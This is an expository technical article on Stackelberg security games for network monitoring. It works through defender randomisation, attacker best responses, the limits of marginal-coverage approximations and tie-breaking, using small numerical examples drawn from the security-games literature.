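# Stackelberg security games for network monitoring: mixed strategies, attacker best responses and attacker oracles

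## The game between a defender who places monitors and an attacker who avoids them

A Stackelberg security game models a contest between an attacker and a defender who cannot protect everything at once. The defender moves first by fixing the probability that she will use each possible deployment. The attacker studies her habits and learns these probabilities, but not which deployment is drawn on the day, and then chooses the attack that suits him best. In network monitoring, a deployment is a placement of monitors, such as intrusion sensors in a computer network, leak detectors along gas pipes, or checkpoints on roads. The attacker wants to reach or damage something valuable without being detected.

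The problem arises because monitors are scarce. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) describes gas utilities whose staff traditionally inspect pipes and customer connections once every two or three years, or when somebody reports an emergency. Portable detectors let them inspect more places, but each utility has only a limited number. In a computer network the scarce resource may be time. Deep packet inspection, which opens a sample of the traffic to look for malicious content, slows the network down, so the defender can inspect only a fraction of all packets (Tambe, Jain and colleagues, *Game Theory for Security*).

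If a defender always watches the same places, the attacker can go around them. Tsai, Yin and colleagues argue in *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security* that even a schedule that repeats only over long periods leaves predictable gaps, because a determined attacker will spend time observing before planning a route. They propose choosing where to monitor at random, with probabilities that reflect the value of each part of the network.

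### The pieces of the game

Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues (2013), in *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy*, define a game in the standard way, as a set of players, the strategies open to each of them, and payoffs. The players here are the defender ("she") and the attacker ("he"). They play on a graph, a set of nodes with links between them. In a computer network, the nodes might be machines and the links the connections between them. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, use a graph to represent a physical site, where the nodes are entrances, junctions and target areas, and the links are corridors along which an intruder can move.

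A pure strategy is one complete plan of action. For the defender, it is a monitor set, the nodes or links she watches at one time. Her resources limit which monitor sets she can use. Often the only limit is a maximum number of monitors. Lin and colleagues add a budget, a cap on the load that sensors may place on a shared server, and a ceiling on the probability that at least one sensor raises a false alarm. Adding even a free sensor can make a deployment unacceptable by pushing this probability above the ceiling.

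The attacker's pure strategy is an attack, and its form depends on the application. In *A Network Monitoring Game with Heterogeneous Component Criticality Levels* (Milošević, Dahan and colleagues, 2019), the attacker strikes a single component, such as part of a water or power network. In Dahan and colleagues' model, he can strike several components at once, up to a fixed number. In Tsai and colleagues' model, an attack is a path from an entry point to a target. For example, a hacker might take over one vulnerable computer and move through adjacent machines until he reaches confidential data.

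A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The defender's mixed strategy assigns a probability to each whole monitor set, and its support is the collection of monitor sets with positive probability. If a monitor set has probability 1/4, she deploys all of it on about a quarter of occasions and some other set on the rest.

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. Expected utility is the average payoff over the random choice of monitors and any randomness in detection, since a sensor may miss an intruder who passes it. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility against the other player's strategy.

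A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other side's equal loss. Milošević and colleagues study a zero-sum game in which each component has a number for how critical it is. The defender loses that number if the attacker hits the component unobserved. They assume that detection lets her limit the damage, so she loses nothing if a sensor covers the component. In *MLN-EIGS* (2026), an attacker tries to escape through a transportation network. The defenders receive 1 if they intercept him and 0 if he gets out, and his utility is his probability of escape. These utilities add up to 1 instead of 0, but the interests are just as opposed, so the same reasoning applies. In a general-sum game, the two sides can value outcomes differently. For example, a thief may get very little for a customer database whose loss ruins the company.

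The moves come in a fixed order:

1. The defender commits to a mixed strategy.
2. The attacker observes the probabilities and works out his best response.
3. Chance draws one monitor set, and the defender deploys it.
4. The attacker carries out his attack without having seen the draw.

### Two hosts and one monitor

Suppose a company has two hosts (computers on its network), a database server worth 3 and a print server worth 1. The defender can monitor only one host at a time, and her monitor detects every attack on that host. The attacker can attack only one host. The game is zero-sum, so if he attacks the unmonitored host, the defender loses its value and he gains the same amount.

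If the defender always watches the database server, the attacker takes the print server and she loses 1. If she always watches the print server, he takes the database server and she loses 3. Her smallest possible loss without randomising is therefore 1.

The defender can instead watch the database server with probability *p* and the print server with probability 1 − *p*. An attack on the database server succeeds when the monitor is elsewhere, so her expected loss from it is 3(1 − *p*). Her expected loss from an attack on the print server is *p*. The attacker chooses the server with the larger expected loss. As *p* rises, the database server becomes a worse target and the print server a better one, so the defender does best when the two are equally attractive. Setting 3(1 − *p*) = *p* gives *p* = 3/4, which lowers her expected loss from 1 to 3/4 without more equipment.

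| Defender's strategy | Loss if he attacks the database server | Loss if he attacks the print server | Loss against his best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch the database server | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always watch the print server | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Watch each with probability 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Watch the database server with probability 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Randomizing helps the defender only if she chooses probabilities that fit the targets' values. If she tosses a fair coin, she loses 3/2, which is more than she would lose by always monitoring the database server.

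Milošević and colleagues proved a general version of this result for networks in which no two sensor locations cover the same component. If *n* locations are worth watching, the defender has *b* monitors, and *w* is the value of the most critical component at a location, her expected loss is (*n* − *b*) divided by the sum of 1/*w* over those *n* locations. For the two servers this gives (2 − 1)/(1/3 + 1), which is again 3/4. The theorem also implies that some locations are not worth monitoring. If the company's network also had a scanner worth 1/2, an attacker who hit it would gain only 1/2 even if it were never monitored. He can expect 3/4 from either server, so the defender can leave the scanner unmonitored.

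Randomising can also help the defender when the game is general-sum. Lin and colleagues analyse a small case with two separate routes to two targets, one perfect sensor, and an attacker who may use both routes at once. An undetected intrusion gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, while a detected one gives him −1 and her 1. If she always covers the same route, he uses only the other one, and she gets −1. If she covers each route half of the time, his expected payoff from each is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so he uses both. One of his two intrusions is then detected, and her payoff rises to 1 − 1 = 0.

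### What the attacker knows, and when

The loss of 3/4 depends on the attacker knowing the probabilities but not the draw. Tambe and colleagues justify assuming that he knows the probabilities on the grounds that the defender has to protect her targets perpetually, whereas the attacker can carry out surveillance, plan carefully and choose when to attack. Even if the defender doesn't publish the probabilities, an attacker who records the monitors' positions on enough occasions can estimate how often each monitor set appears. If the draws are independent, these observations don't reveal which set will be drawn next.

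It is also cautious to assume that the attacker is fully informed. In a zero-sum game, a mixed strategy that limits the defender's expected loss to 3/4 against such an attacker also limits it to 3/4 against a less informed one, because no attack causes a larger expected loss. General-sum games offer no such guarantee, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) says that a defender who is unsure what the attacker can observe faces an unresolved dilemma in choosing a strategy.

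The defender must, however, keep the draw secret. Suppose the attacker can see which host has the monitor before he acts. On three days out of four it is on the database server, so he attacks the print server and the defender loses 1. On the fourth day he attacks the database server and she loses 3. Her average loss is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 3/2, which is twice her loss when the draw is hidden and more than the loss of 1 from a fixed monitor. Lin and colleagues show that once the attacker can see the draw, the defender's expected utility is a weighted average of what each monitor set would earn her if she used it openly. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so she would do at least as well by always using the best single monitor set.

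A network operator has to move monitors, or at least switch them on and off, before an attacker has time to locate them, because a sensor that stays in one place for a year is effectively a pure strategy against a patient attacker.

### From markets to airports

The model is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm, the leader, sets its output first, anticipating how the other firms, the followers, will respond. In a security game, the defender is the leader and the attacker is the follower.

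Games about searching networks have a separate history. Dahan and colleagues present their inspection game as a generalisation of John von Neumann's 1953 hide-and-seek game, in which a robber hides in a safe house at a road intersection and a police unit simultaneously picks one road to search. Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, studied an evader who picks a path between two nodes while an interdictor sets up an inspection point on one link. They were motivated by the efforts of the United States and its allies to stop drugs and precursor chemicals on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean. Both sides randomise. The number of possible paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but Washburn and Wood showed that network-flow techniques find the optimal strategies in polynomial time, without listing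 the paths.

Other interdiction models already had a leader and a follower, but the leader did not make a random choice hidden from the follower. In the version Tsai and colleagues describe, the leader destroys or lengthens some links, and the follower then takes the shortest remaining path. They rejected this approach for policing a subway because it produces a fixed defence.

In a security game, the leader commits to a randomised strategy. The first users of these games guarded physical places. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that began randomising the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the routes of canine patrols inside its terminals in August 2007. Staff can adjust or override its schedule when local circumstances require it. The US Federal Air Marshals Service began using a related program, IRIS,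 for international flights in October 2009, and according to Tambe and colleagues, the Coast Guard adopted another, PROTECT, for its patrols of the port of Boston in April 2011. These cases show that large organisations can work with schedules that a computer randomises, but they are weaker evidence for network monitoring, where the defender faces a different kind of problem.

### Monitors that overlap and attacks that travel

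Airport terminals and individual flights are separate targets. In Tambe and colleagues' definition of a security game, the payoff depends only on which target the attacker chooses and whether the defender covers it. A successful attack on one terminal does the same damage whether or not the police were guarding another. To calculate expected utilities, the defender therefore needs only the marginal coverage of each target, which is the probability that the target has a guard, regardless of where the other guards are.

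One monitor in a network can detect many attacks. Milošević and colleagues assign to each sensor location the group of components that a sensor there would cover, and these groups may overlap. In their illustration, one location covers five of the seven components, and another covers only one of those five. A sensor at the second location is useful on its own but adds no coverage if there is already a sensor at the first. Dahan and colleagues rely on the general form of this property, which is that adding a detector to a placement never helps more than adding it to a smaller placement contained in it.

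An attack may also have to pass several monitors, and its chance of success then depends on which monitors are placed together. Suppose an intruder's route crosses two links and monitors never miss. If the defender watches both links half of the time and neither link the other half, the intruder gets through half of the time. If she instead always watches exactly one link, chosen with equal probability, he never gets through. The marginal coverage of each link is 1/2 in both cases, so a mixed strategy for a network has to assign probabilities to whole monitor sets.

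A defender with five monitors and 100 links can place them in more than 75 million ways, each of which is a pure strategy. Dahan and colleagues note that in large networks each player can easily have 10^60 pure strategies. Tsai and colleagues tested DOBSS, the solver behind the Los Angeles airport schedules and then the fastest known for general games of this type, on graphs in which every node is linked to every other. Even with only one entry point, one target and two checkpoints, it could solve graphs of at most nine nodes within their 20-minute limit.

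## Computing the defender's expected utility against each attack

Finding a good mixed strategy in a large network is hard, but evaluating one against a given attack is usually easier. For each monitor set in the support, the defender calculates the probability that the attack gets past it, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by the probability of choosing that set. The calculation depends on how reliable the monitors are and on what each side gains or loses from a detection.

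### Monitors that never miss

Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011), in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, ask where the Mumbai police should place road checkpoints after the attacks of 2008. The attacker travels from a starting point, such as a landing spot on the coast, to a target of his choice. Any checkpoint on his path stops him. If he meets none, he gains the target's value and the defender loses it.

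For a monitor set *S* and an attack *A*, an indicator *z*(*S*, *A*) equals 1 if the two overlap and 0 if they do not. If the defender plays *S* with probability *x*(*S*), and a successful attack costs her *v*(*A*), then

expected loss from *A* = *v*(*A*) × Σ *x*(*S*) × [1 − *z*(*S*, *A*)],

where the sum runs over all the monitor sets in the support. The bracket removes every set that would catch the attacker, so the expected loss is the value of the attack times the total probability of the sets that miss it. Suppose a target is worth 10 and the defender uses three monitor sets with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If only the first set has a checkpoint on the attacker's path, her expected loss is 10 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 5. She can add these probabilities because she deploys exactly one set at a time.

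An attack can also be a group of people instead of a path. In Wang, Yin and An (2016), *Computing Optimal Monitoring Strategy for Detecting Terrorist Plots*, a security agency watches some members of a network of suspects, and a planner recruits a connected group of them. The agency foils the plot if it is watching at least one recruit. The value of an attack depends on the recruits' abilities and the links between them, but the defender's expected utility is still the same sum over monitor sets.

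### Monitors that sometimes miss

Most sensors are less reliable than this. In the model of Lin and colleagues, a sensor on link *e* detects a passing intruder with some probability *p*(*e*), and a link without a sensor has *p*(*e*) = 0. For a fixed monitor set, the intruder completes his route undetected only if he escapes every sensor along it, so the defender multiplies the chances of escape:

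*q*(*S*, route) = product of [1 − *p*(*e*)] over the links *e* of the route.

She then averages over her monitor sets to get the non-detection probability of the route against her mixed strategy, Σ *x*(*S*) × *q*(*S*, route).

For each deployment, the defender has to multiply the intruder's escape probabilities across the links of his route, and only then average over deployments. For example, a route might have two links, with a sensor for the first that detects 76 percent of intruders and one for the second that detects 58 percent. If the defender deploys both sensors half of the time and neither the other half, the intruder escapes with probability 0.24 × 0.42, or about 0.10, when both are in place, and always escapes when neither is. His average escape probability is therefore 0.55. If she instead deploys exactly one sensor each time, chosen by coin toss, the average is (0.24 + 0.42)/2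 = 0.33. Each sensor is active half of the time under both strategies, so averaging link by link and then multiplying would incorrectly give 0.62 × 0.71 = 0.44 for both.

Multiplying the chances of failure for a fixed set of sensors assumes that they fail independently, which is not always realistic. Bahamondes and Dahan (2024), in *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, make the same assumption, although they note that rain, strong wind and intense sunlight can impair the drones that inspect pipelines. If the same storm blinds two drones, the product makes the defence look better than it is.

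In Bahamondes and Dahan's own model, the attacker damages components, such as pipes, instead of following a route. Each detector covers a group of components and has a detection probability that depends on its location. To find the expected number of undetected attacks, the defender multiplies the miss probabilities of the detectors covering each attacked component, then adds these products. Suppose the attacker hits two pipes, one covered by two detectors and the other by only one of them, and each detector has a detection probability of 1/2. The first attack goes undetected with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2, so the expected number of undetected attacks is 3/4.

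Replacing probabilities with their logarithms can also make a model incorrect. Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection*, consider sensors, such as security cameras, that stay in one place while the defender randomises the directions in which they point. A camera has a new chance to detect the intruder at every node of his path that it covers, so its miss probability enters the product once for each such node. Their payoff is the logarithm of this product (with a minus sign for the defender), which turns multiplication into addition and avoids numerical problems with very small values.

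For a fixed camera setting, this does not change which outcome is better, because a smaller probability has a smaller logarithm. When the defender randomises, however, averaging the logarithms ranks strategies by the geometric mean of the miss probabilities instead of their ordinary average. In the example with two sensors, the geometric mean is 0.32 under both strategies, but the intruder escapes 55 percent of the time under one and 33 percent under the other. An optimal strategy for the logarithmic game therefore may not minimise the intruder's chance of getting through.

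For some attacks, the defender's expected utility has no convenient formula even when the monitor set is fixed. For example, if malware spreads at random from machine to machine, the defender may have to estimate her utility by simulation.

### Separate payoffs, costs and false alarms

So far a detected attack has been worth nothing to either side. Lin and colleagues give each target four payoffs, one to each player for a detected attack and one to each for an undetected attack. If *q* is the non-detection probability of a route against the defender's mixed strategy, each player's expected utility from that route is

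*q* × (payoff if undetected) + (1 − *q*) × (payoff if detected).

With the payoffs from the two-route example, the attacker's expected utility is 3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1 and the defender's is −*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 2*q*. For the pair of sensors above, deploying both together gives the attacker 1.20 and the defender −0.10, while deploying one at a time gives the attacker 0.32 and the defender 0.34. The switch to one at a time raises the defender's utility by 0.44 and lowers the attacker's by 0.88. These amounts can differ because the game is general-sum. If the attacker attacks several targets at once, each player's utilities are added across the targets. If he doesn't attack, both players get 0.

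The cost of the sensors and their false alarms do not appear in these utilities. Instead, they determine which monitor sets the defender may use. In their tests, Lin and colleagues allow three kinds of sensor on each link, with the following basic settings:

| Detection probability | False-alarm probability | Cost | Load on the shared server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0015 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.0035 | 1.20 | 0 |
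| 0.76 | 0.0055 | 1.35 | 0.85 |

Costs and server loads add up across a monitor set. False alarms are again assumed to be independent, so the probability of at least one is 1 minus the product of each sensor's probability of raising none. For three of the strongest sensors, this is 1 − 0.9945³, or 1.64 percent. If the ceiling were 1.5 percent, the defender could not use this set, but she could replace one of the three with a sensor of the middle type, which lowers the probability to 1.44 percent.

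Every monitor set in the support has to respect the limits by itself, so the defender cannot offset a deployment that exceeds a limit on Monday with one that stays well below it on Tuesday. Treating false alarms as a limit means that she gains nothing by reducing them once they are below it. An operator whose staff lose time over each alarm might prefer to include that time in the utilities.

### From single attacks to the worth of a strategy

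All these formulas, apart from the logarithmic one, average the defender's true utility over her monitor sets:

*U*(mixed strategy, *A*) = Σ *x*(*S*) × *U*(*S*, *A*).

This expression is linear in the probabilities. If the defender moves 0.1 of probability from one monitor set to another, her expected utility against *A* changes by a tenth of the difference between the two sets' utilities against *A*, whatever the probabilities of the other sets.

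The same linearity applies to the attacker. If he randomises, his expected utility is a weighted average of his expected utilities from the individual attacks, so the defender needs to check only pure attacks to find the attacker's highest expected utility.

In a zero-sum game, the attacker's best attack is the worst one for the defender, so the value of her mixed strategy is her minimum expected utility over all pure attacks. In the earlier example with two hosts, her expected utilities against the two attacks are −3(1 − *p*) and −*p*, where *p* is the probability that she watches the database server. Plotted against *p*, these are two straight lines, and the value of her strategy is the lower of the two. It rises until the lines cross at *p* = 3/4 and then falls. With more monitor sets, the lines become hyperplanes, but their minimum is still concave and piecewise linear.

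Concavity means that a mix of two strategies is worth at least as much to the defender as the weighted average of their values. For example, always watching the database server is worth −1 and always watching the print server is worth −3, which average −2, but watching each with probability 1/2 is worth −3/2. Concavity also means that if no small change in the probabilities improves the strategy, no large change does either. Neither property is guaranteed in a general-sum game, because the attacker maximizes his own payoff and the defender's utility can jump when he switches attacks.

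### Why marginal coverage is not enough

The sums above run over monitor sets, and there may be far too many to list. Marginal coverage needs only 100 numbers for a network with 100 links.

Tsai and colleagues built their method for the Seoul subway on these numbers. Their linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, has one variable per link for that link's coverage and one per node for the chance of catching the intruder by the time he reaches it. The chance of capture can rise along each link by at most that link's coverage. In effect, the program adds up the coverage along the intruder's route and treats the total as the probability of catching him. Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010) applied an approximation of this kind, called RANGER, to part of the Mumbai road network in *Urban Security*.

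Adding the marginals along a route gives the correct detection probability if the defender has only one monitor, because it cannot be on two links at once. With more monitors, the sum may be too high. Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018), in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, give a short proof that it is never too low. The sum equals the average number of monitors on the route, so a draw that puts two monitors there counts twice in the sum but only once in the detection probability.

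Jain and colleagues show how much this matters with a four-link network. Links 1, 2 and 3 run in parallel from the entry point to a target worth 1. Link 4 runs from that target to a second target worth 2. The defender has two perfect monitors.

RANGER computes a coverage *a* on each parallel link and *b* on link 4 that make the two targets equally attractive, so 1 − *a* = 2(1 − *a* − *b*). Using both monitors fully requires 3*a* + *b* = 2. The solution is *a* = 3/5 and *b* = 1/5, with a predicted loss of 2/5 at either target.

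No mixed strategy with two monitors achieves this. The most even way to produce the required coverage is to play each pair of parallel links with probability 4/15 and each pair that includes link 4 with probability 1/15. An intruder who takes link 1 to the second target gets through only when the monitors are on links 2 and 3, which happens with probability 4/15. The defender's expected loss is therefore 2 × 4/15 = 8/15.

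Jain and colleagues state a loss of at least 4/5 for this case, but their general formula gives 8/15. The defender does lose 4/5 if she produces the same coverage by always pairing link 4 with link 1, which leaves both links unwatched at the same time 2/5 of the time.

The defender does better by playing each pair of parallel links with probability 2/9 and each pair that includes link 4 with probability 1/9. The intruder then reaches the first target with probability 4/9 and the second with probability 2/9, so the defender's expected loss is 4/9 in either case. This is the smallest loss she can guarantee, as a later section proves.

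| Mixed strategy | Loss predicted by adding marginals | True loss at the first target | True loss at the second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/15 on each parallel pair, 1/15 on each pair with link 4 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 8/15 |
| Same coverage, but link 4 always paired with link 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| 2/9 on each parallel pair, 1/9 on each pair with link 4 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |

The first two rows have identical marginals but different losses.

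The error has no upper limit. Suppose the second target is worth *H* instead of 2. RANGER then sets *a* = (*H* + 1)/(2*H* + 1) and *b* = (*H* − 1)/(2*H* + 1). Its predicted probability that an intruder heading for the second target escapes is 1/(2*H* + 1), which shrinks as *H* grows and keeps the predicted loss below 1/2.

But whenever one monitor is on link 4, the other has to be on a parallel link. If the intruder picks a parallel link at random, a third of the time he picks the monitored one. RANGER then counts both monitors, although the second adds nothing. The wasted coverage is *b*/3, which approaches 1/6 as *H* grows. The true chance of escape therefore stays above 1/6, and the true loss exceeds *H*/6. For *H* = 100, RANGER predicts a loss of about 0.5, while every strategy with RANGER's marginals loses at least 16.9. If the defender instead always watched link 4 and put the other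 monitor on a random parallel link, she would lose at most 2/3, however large *H* was.

This is consistent with a guarantee that Tsai and colleagues proved for their linear program. If the defender places each of *r* monitors independently, in proportion to the computed coverage, she achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/*r*)^*r* of the best possible result, which is 3/4 for two monitors. They measure the result by the total value of all the targets minus the expected damage. With *H* = 100, the targets are worth 101 in total, and independent placement loses about 25. The defender keeps about three quarters of the total value, but her loss is almost 40 times what it needs to be, so the guarantee is weak for an operator who cares about damage.

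Tsai and colleagues also compared their program with an exact solver on 1,000 random graphs with up to 20 nodes and 20 links, and the two found the same strategy in 84.1 percent of cases. The approximation is therefore often harmless on small graphs, but this figure does not measure how large the errors were in the other cases. No real mixed strategy can do better than the program predicts, so the prediction is still useful as an upper bound.

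### When marginal coverage is enough

If each attack touches only one target and only that target's coverage matters, as with airport terminals, the defender can calculate her expected utility from the marginal probability that each target is covered. To put this coverage into practice, she also needs a mixed strategy over the allowed sets of monitors that produces those probabilities.

Wang and colleagues start their algorithm with the simpler case in which the planner recruits only one suspect. The agency's expected loss is then that suspect's capability value times the probability that it is not watching him. It can therefore choose the coverage probabilities directly, as long as none exceeds 1 and their total does not exceed the number of people it can watch.

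If the defender may watch any group of hosts up to a fixed size, she can turn any coverage probabilities that sum to at most that size into a mixed strategy. Suppose she has two monitors and wants to cover hosts A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. She lays these numbers end to end as segments of a line of length 2, picks a random point between 0 and 1, and watches the hosts whose segments contain that point and the point 1 further along. She then watches A and B with probability 0.5, A and C with probability 0.3, and B and C with probability 0.2, which gives the coverage she wanted. Bahamondes and Dahan state the general result for an attacker who spreads his attacks over *m* components and can realise any such set of marginal probabilities by mixing at most *m* + 1 pure strategies.

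Other restrictions can make the desired coverage impossible. Suppose each sensor costs 1.35 and the defender's budget is 2. She can afford only one sensor at a time, so the coverage of two links can add up to at most 1. She therefore can't cover each link 74 percent of the time, even though doing so would cost just under 2 on average. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) describes the feasible marginals as the convex hull of the pure strategies, meaning all weighted averages of the coverage that individual monitor sets provide.

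*Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) gives a condition under which this problem does not arise. Each constraint limits how many assignments the defender can make within some group. If she can sort the constraints into two families, so that any two groups in the same family are either nested or disjoint, then every set of marginals that satisfies the constraints has a corresponding mixture. For example, if each monitor can go to at most one host and each host can receive at most one monitor, the limits on monitors form one family and the limits on hosts form the other. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) uses the Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem for this case, which also gives an efficient way to find the mixture. The condition fails in the model of the US air marshals' schedules, where the constraints overlap.

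Several mixed strategies may produce the same coverage probabilities. Suppose a defender with two monitors wants to watch each of four hosts half of the time. She could alternate at random between A with B and C with D, or she could choose evenly among all six pairs. Both strategies give her the same expected utility if the attacker doesn't observe any of the monitors' positions. But if he discovers a monitor on A, he can infer under the first strategy that C is unmonitored, whereas under the second C still has a monitor with probability 1/3. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) therefore recommends the most random mixed strategy that has the required coverage probabilities, and warns that standard algorithms tend to produce strategies that mix only a few sets of hosts.

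For attacks along routes, adding marginals can be correct if the limit on monitors applies only on average. In the network with three parallel links, the defender could watch all three 3/5 of the time, link 4 alone 1/5 of the time, and nothing otherwise. This uses two monitors on average and loses exactly the 2/5 RANGER predicts. Dahan, Amin and Jaillet found general conditions under which such a mixture exists in networks without cycles, and Matuschke (2022), in *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems*, extended the result to routes in any directed network. Neither result caps the number of links the defender may inspect at once, so they suit a defender who pays for each inspection but not one who has only two sensors.

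Packet inspection is another case where an average limit makes sense. In Vaněk, Yin and colleagues (2012), *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks*, each node on a packet's path inspects a chosen fraction of its traffic, and the budget limits the average delay across the network. The nodes choose packets independently, so a malicious packet escapes with probability equal to the product of (1 − inspection rate) along its path. The inspection rates are therefore enough to compute the defender's expected utility, but that utility is no longer linear in them. If two nodes on a path each inspect half of the packets, a malicious packet escapes a quarter of the time, whereas it would never escape if one node inspected every packet and the other inspected none. The defender has only a few rates to choose, but she cannot optimize them with an ordinary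 linear program.

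## The attacker's best response, ties, and what the defender gains by committing first

The attacker sees the defender's probabilities and ranks the attacks by his own payoffs. Let *V*(*x*, *A*) be his expected utility from attack *A* when the defender plays the mixed strategy *x*. His best-response set contains every attack that no other attack beats:

BR(*x*) = { *A* : *V*(*x*, *A*) ≥ *V*(*x*, *A*′) for every attack *A*′ }.

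If the attacker has only one best response, the defender can predict what he will do. If he has several, they are all equally good for him, but some may be worse for the defender than others.

Suppose a company has two hosts and one perfect monitor, which is on host 1 with probability *p* and on host 2 otherwise. An undetected attack on host 1 gives the attacker 2 and costs the defender 1. An undetected attack on host 2 gives him only 1 but costs her 4, perhaps because it holds medical records that sell for little but whose loss brings a large fine. A detected attack gives both players 0. The expected utilities are then:

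| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on host 1 | 2(1 − *p*) | −(1 − *p*) |
| Attack on host 2 | *p* | −4*p* |

The attacker prefers host 1 when *p* is below 2/3 and host 2 when *p* is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, both hosts give him an expected payoff of 2/3.

### One region for each attack

The point *p* = 2/3 divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a region where host 1 is a best response and a region where host 2 is. With three monitor sets, the mixed strategies form a triangle with a pure strategy at each corner, and straight lines divide the triangle into polygons. In general, an attack's region is the set of all mixed strategies to which that attack is a best response. Lin and colleagues point out that each region is a closed polytope, a flat-sided shape that includes its boundary, because every condition *V*(*x*, *A*) ≥ *V*(*x*, *A*′) is a linear inequality in the defender's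 probabilities. Together, the regions cover all the defender's mixed strategies, because the attacker always has a best response.

Inside each region the attack stays the same, so the defender's expected utility is linear in her mixed strategy. She can therefore find the best mixed strategy in each region and choose the best of those, using the linear programs described in a later section.

A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. In the region where the attacker targets host 1, the defender's utility −(1 − *p*) rises with *p*, so she does best at the upper end, *p* = 2/3. In the region where he targets host 2, her utility −4*p* falls with *p*, so she does best at the lower end, which is also 2/3. At that point she prefers an attack on host 1 to one on host 2, so she monitors host 1 as much as she can without driving the attacker to host 2.

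When a corner like this one mixes *k* monitor sets, at least *k* attacks are tied as best responses, because fixing *k* probabilities that add up to 1 takes *k* − 1 equalities between attacks. An optimal corner that mixes 20 monitor sets therefore leaves the attacker at least 20 equally good attacks.

### Favourable and unfavourable ties

At *p* = 2/3, the attacker is indifferent between hosts 1 and 2, but the defender gets −1/3 if he attacks host 1 and −8/3 if he attacks host 2. Under strong tie-breaking, he picks the tied attack that is best for her. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is her best commitment under this rule, together with his response. Here, she sets *p* = 2/3 and he attacks host 1. Under pessimistic tie-breaking, he picks the tied attack that is worst for her.

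| *p* | Attacker's utility from host 1 | Attacker's utility from host 2 | Defender's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 | −0.34 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 or −8/3 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −2.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |

Under the pessimistic rule, the defender's utility climbs towards −1/3 as *p* approaches 2/3 from below, then drops to −8/3 at 2/3. For any *p* below 2/3, there is a better one closer to 2/3, so the problem has no maximum, only a least upper bound (supremum) of −1/3. Under strong tie-breaking, each best-response region includes its boundary, so the defender's utility reaches a maximum in each region, and she can choose the largest of these finitely many maxima.

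Lin and colleagues give another example in which the defender's payoff has no maximum, this time because of a tie between attacking and staying away. One route leads to one target. The defender gains 3 if she catches the attacker and loses 1 if he gets through. He loses 1 if caught and gains 1 if he gets through. If she detects him with probability *p*, he attacks whenever *p* is below 1/2, and her expected payoff is 4*p* − 1. This approaches 1 as *p* approaches 1/2, but at 1/2 he is indifferent, and under pessimistic tie-breaking he stays away and she gets 0. Because she gains from catching him, she wants *p* to be just low enough that he still attacks.

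In practice, the defender can use a strategy that comes close to the supremum. For a related class of leader-follower games, Coniglio (2018) gives an algorithm that computes the supremum and, if no strategy reaches it, finds one within a chosen amount of it. In the two-host example, a defender willing to give up 0.01 can set *p* to 2/3 − 0.01, or about 0.657.

### If neither side moves first

If the attacker cannot observe the defender's probabilities, the two sides in effect choose at the same time. The usual solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

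The two-host game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the monitor is always on host 1, the attacker goes to host 2, and the defender then wants to move the monitor there. In the only equilibrium, each side randomises so that the other is indifferent between the two hosts. The defender therefore sets *p* = 2/3 again. If the attacker attacks host 1 with probability *a*, the defender loses 4(1 − *a*) on average by watching host 1 and *a* by watching host 2. These losses are equal when *a* = 4/5, which gives her an expected utility of −4/5.

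| Situation | *p* | Attack | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed monitor, position known | 0 | Host 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Simultaneous play | 2/3 | Host 1 with probability 4/5 | −4/5 | 2/3 |
| Commitment, favourable tie | 2/3 | Host 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Commitment just below the tie | 0.66 | Host 1 | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Commitment, unfavourable tie | 2/3 | Host 2 | −8/3 | 2/3 |

The defender uses the same probabilities in simultaneous play as in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, but she does worse because the attacker chooses host 2, where a breach does her more damage, a fifth of the time. If he always attacked host 1, she would want to watch it all the time, and he would then do better at host 2. A defender who has committed is also tempted to watch host 1 all the time, because she knows he will attack it, but she must still leave it unwatched a third of the time. If he suspects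 that she will override the random draw, she loses the benefit of committing.

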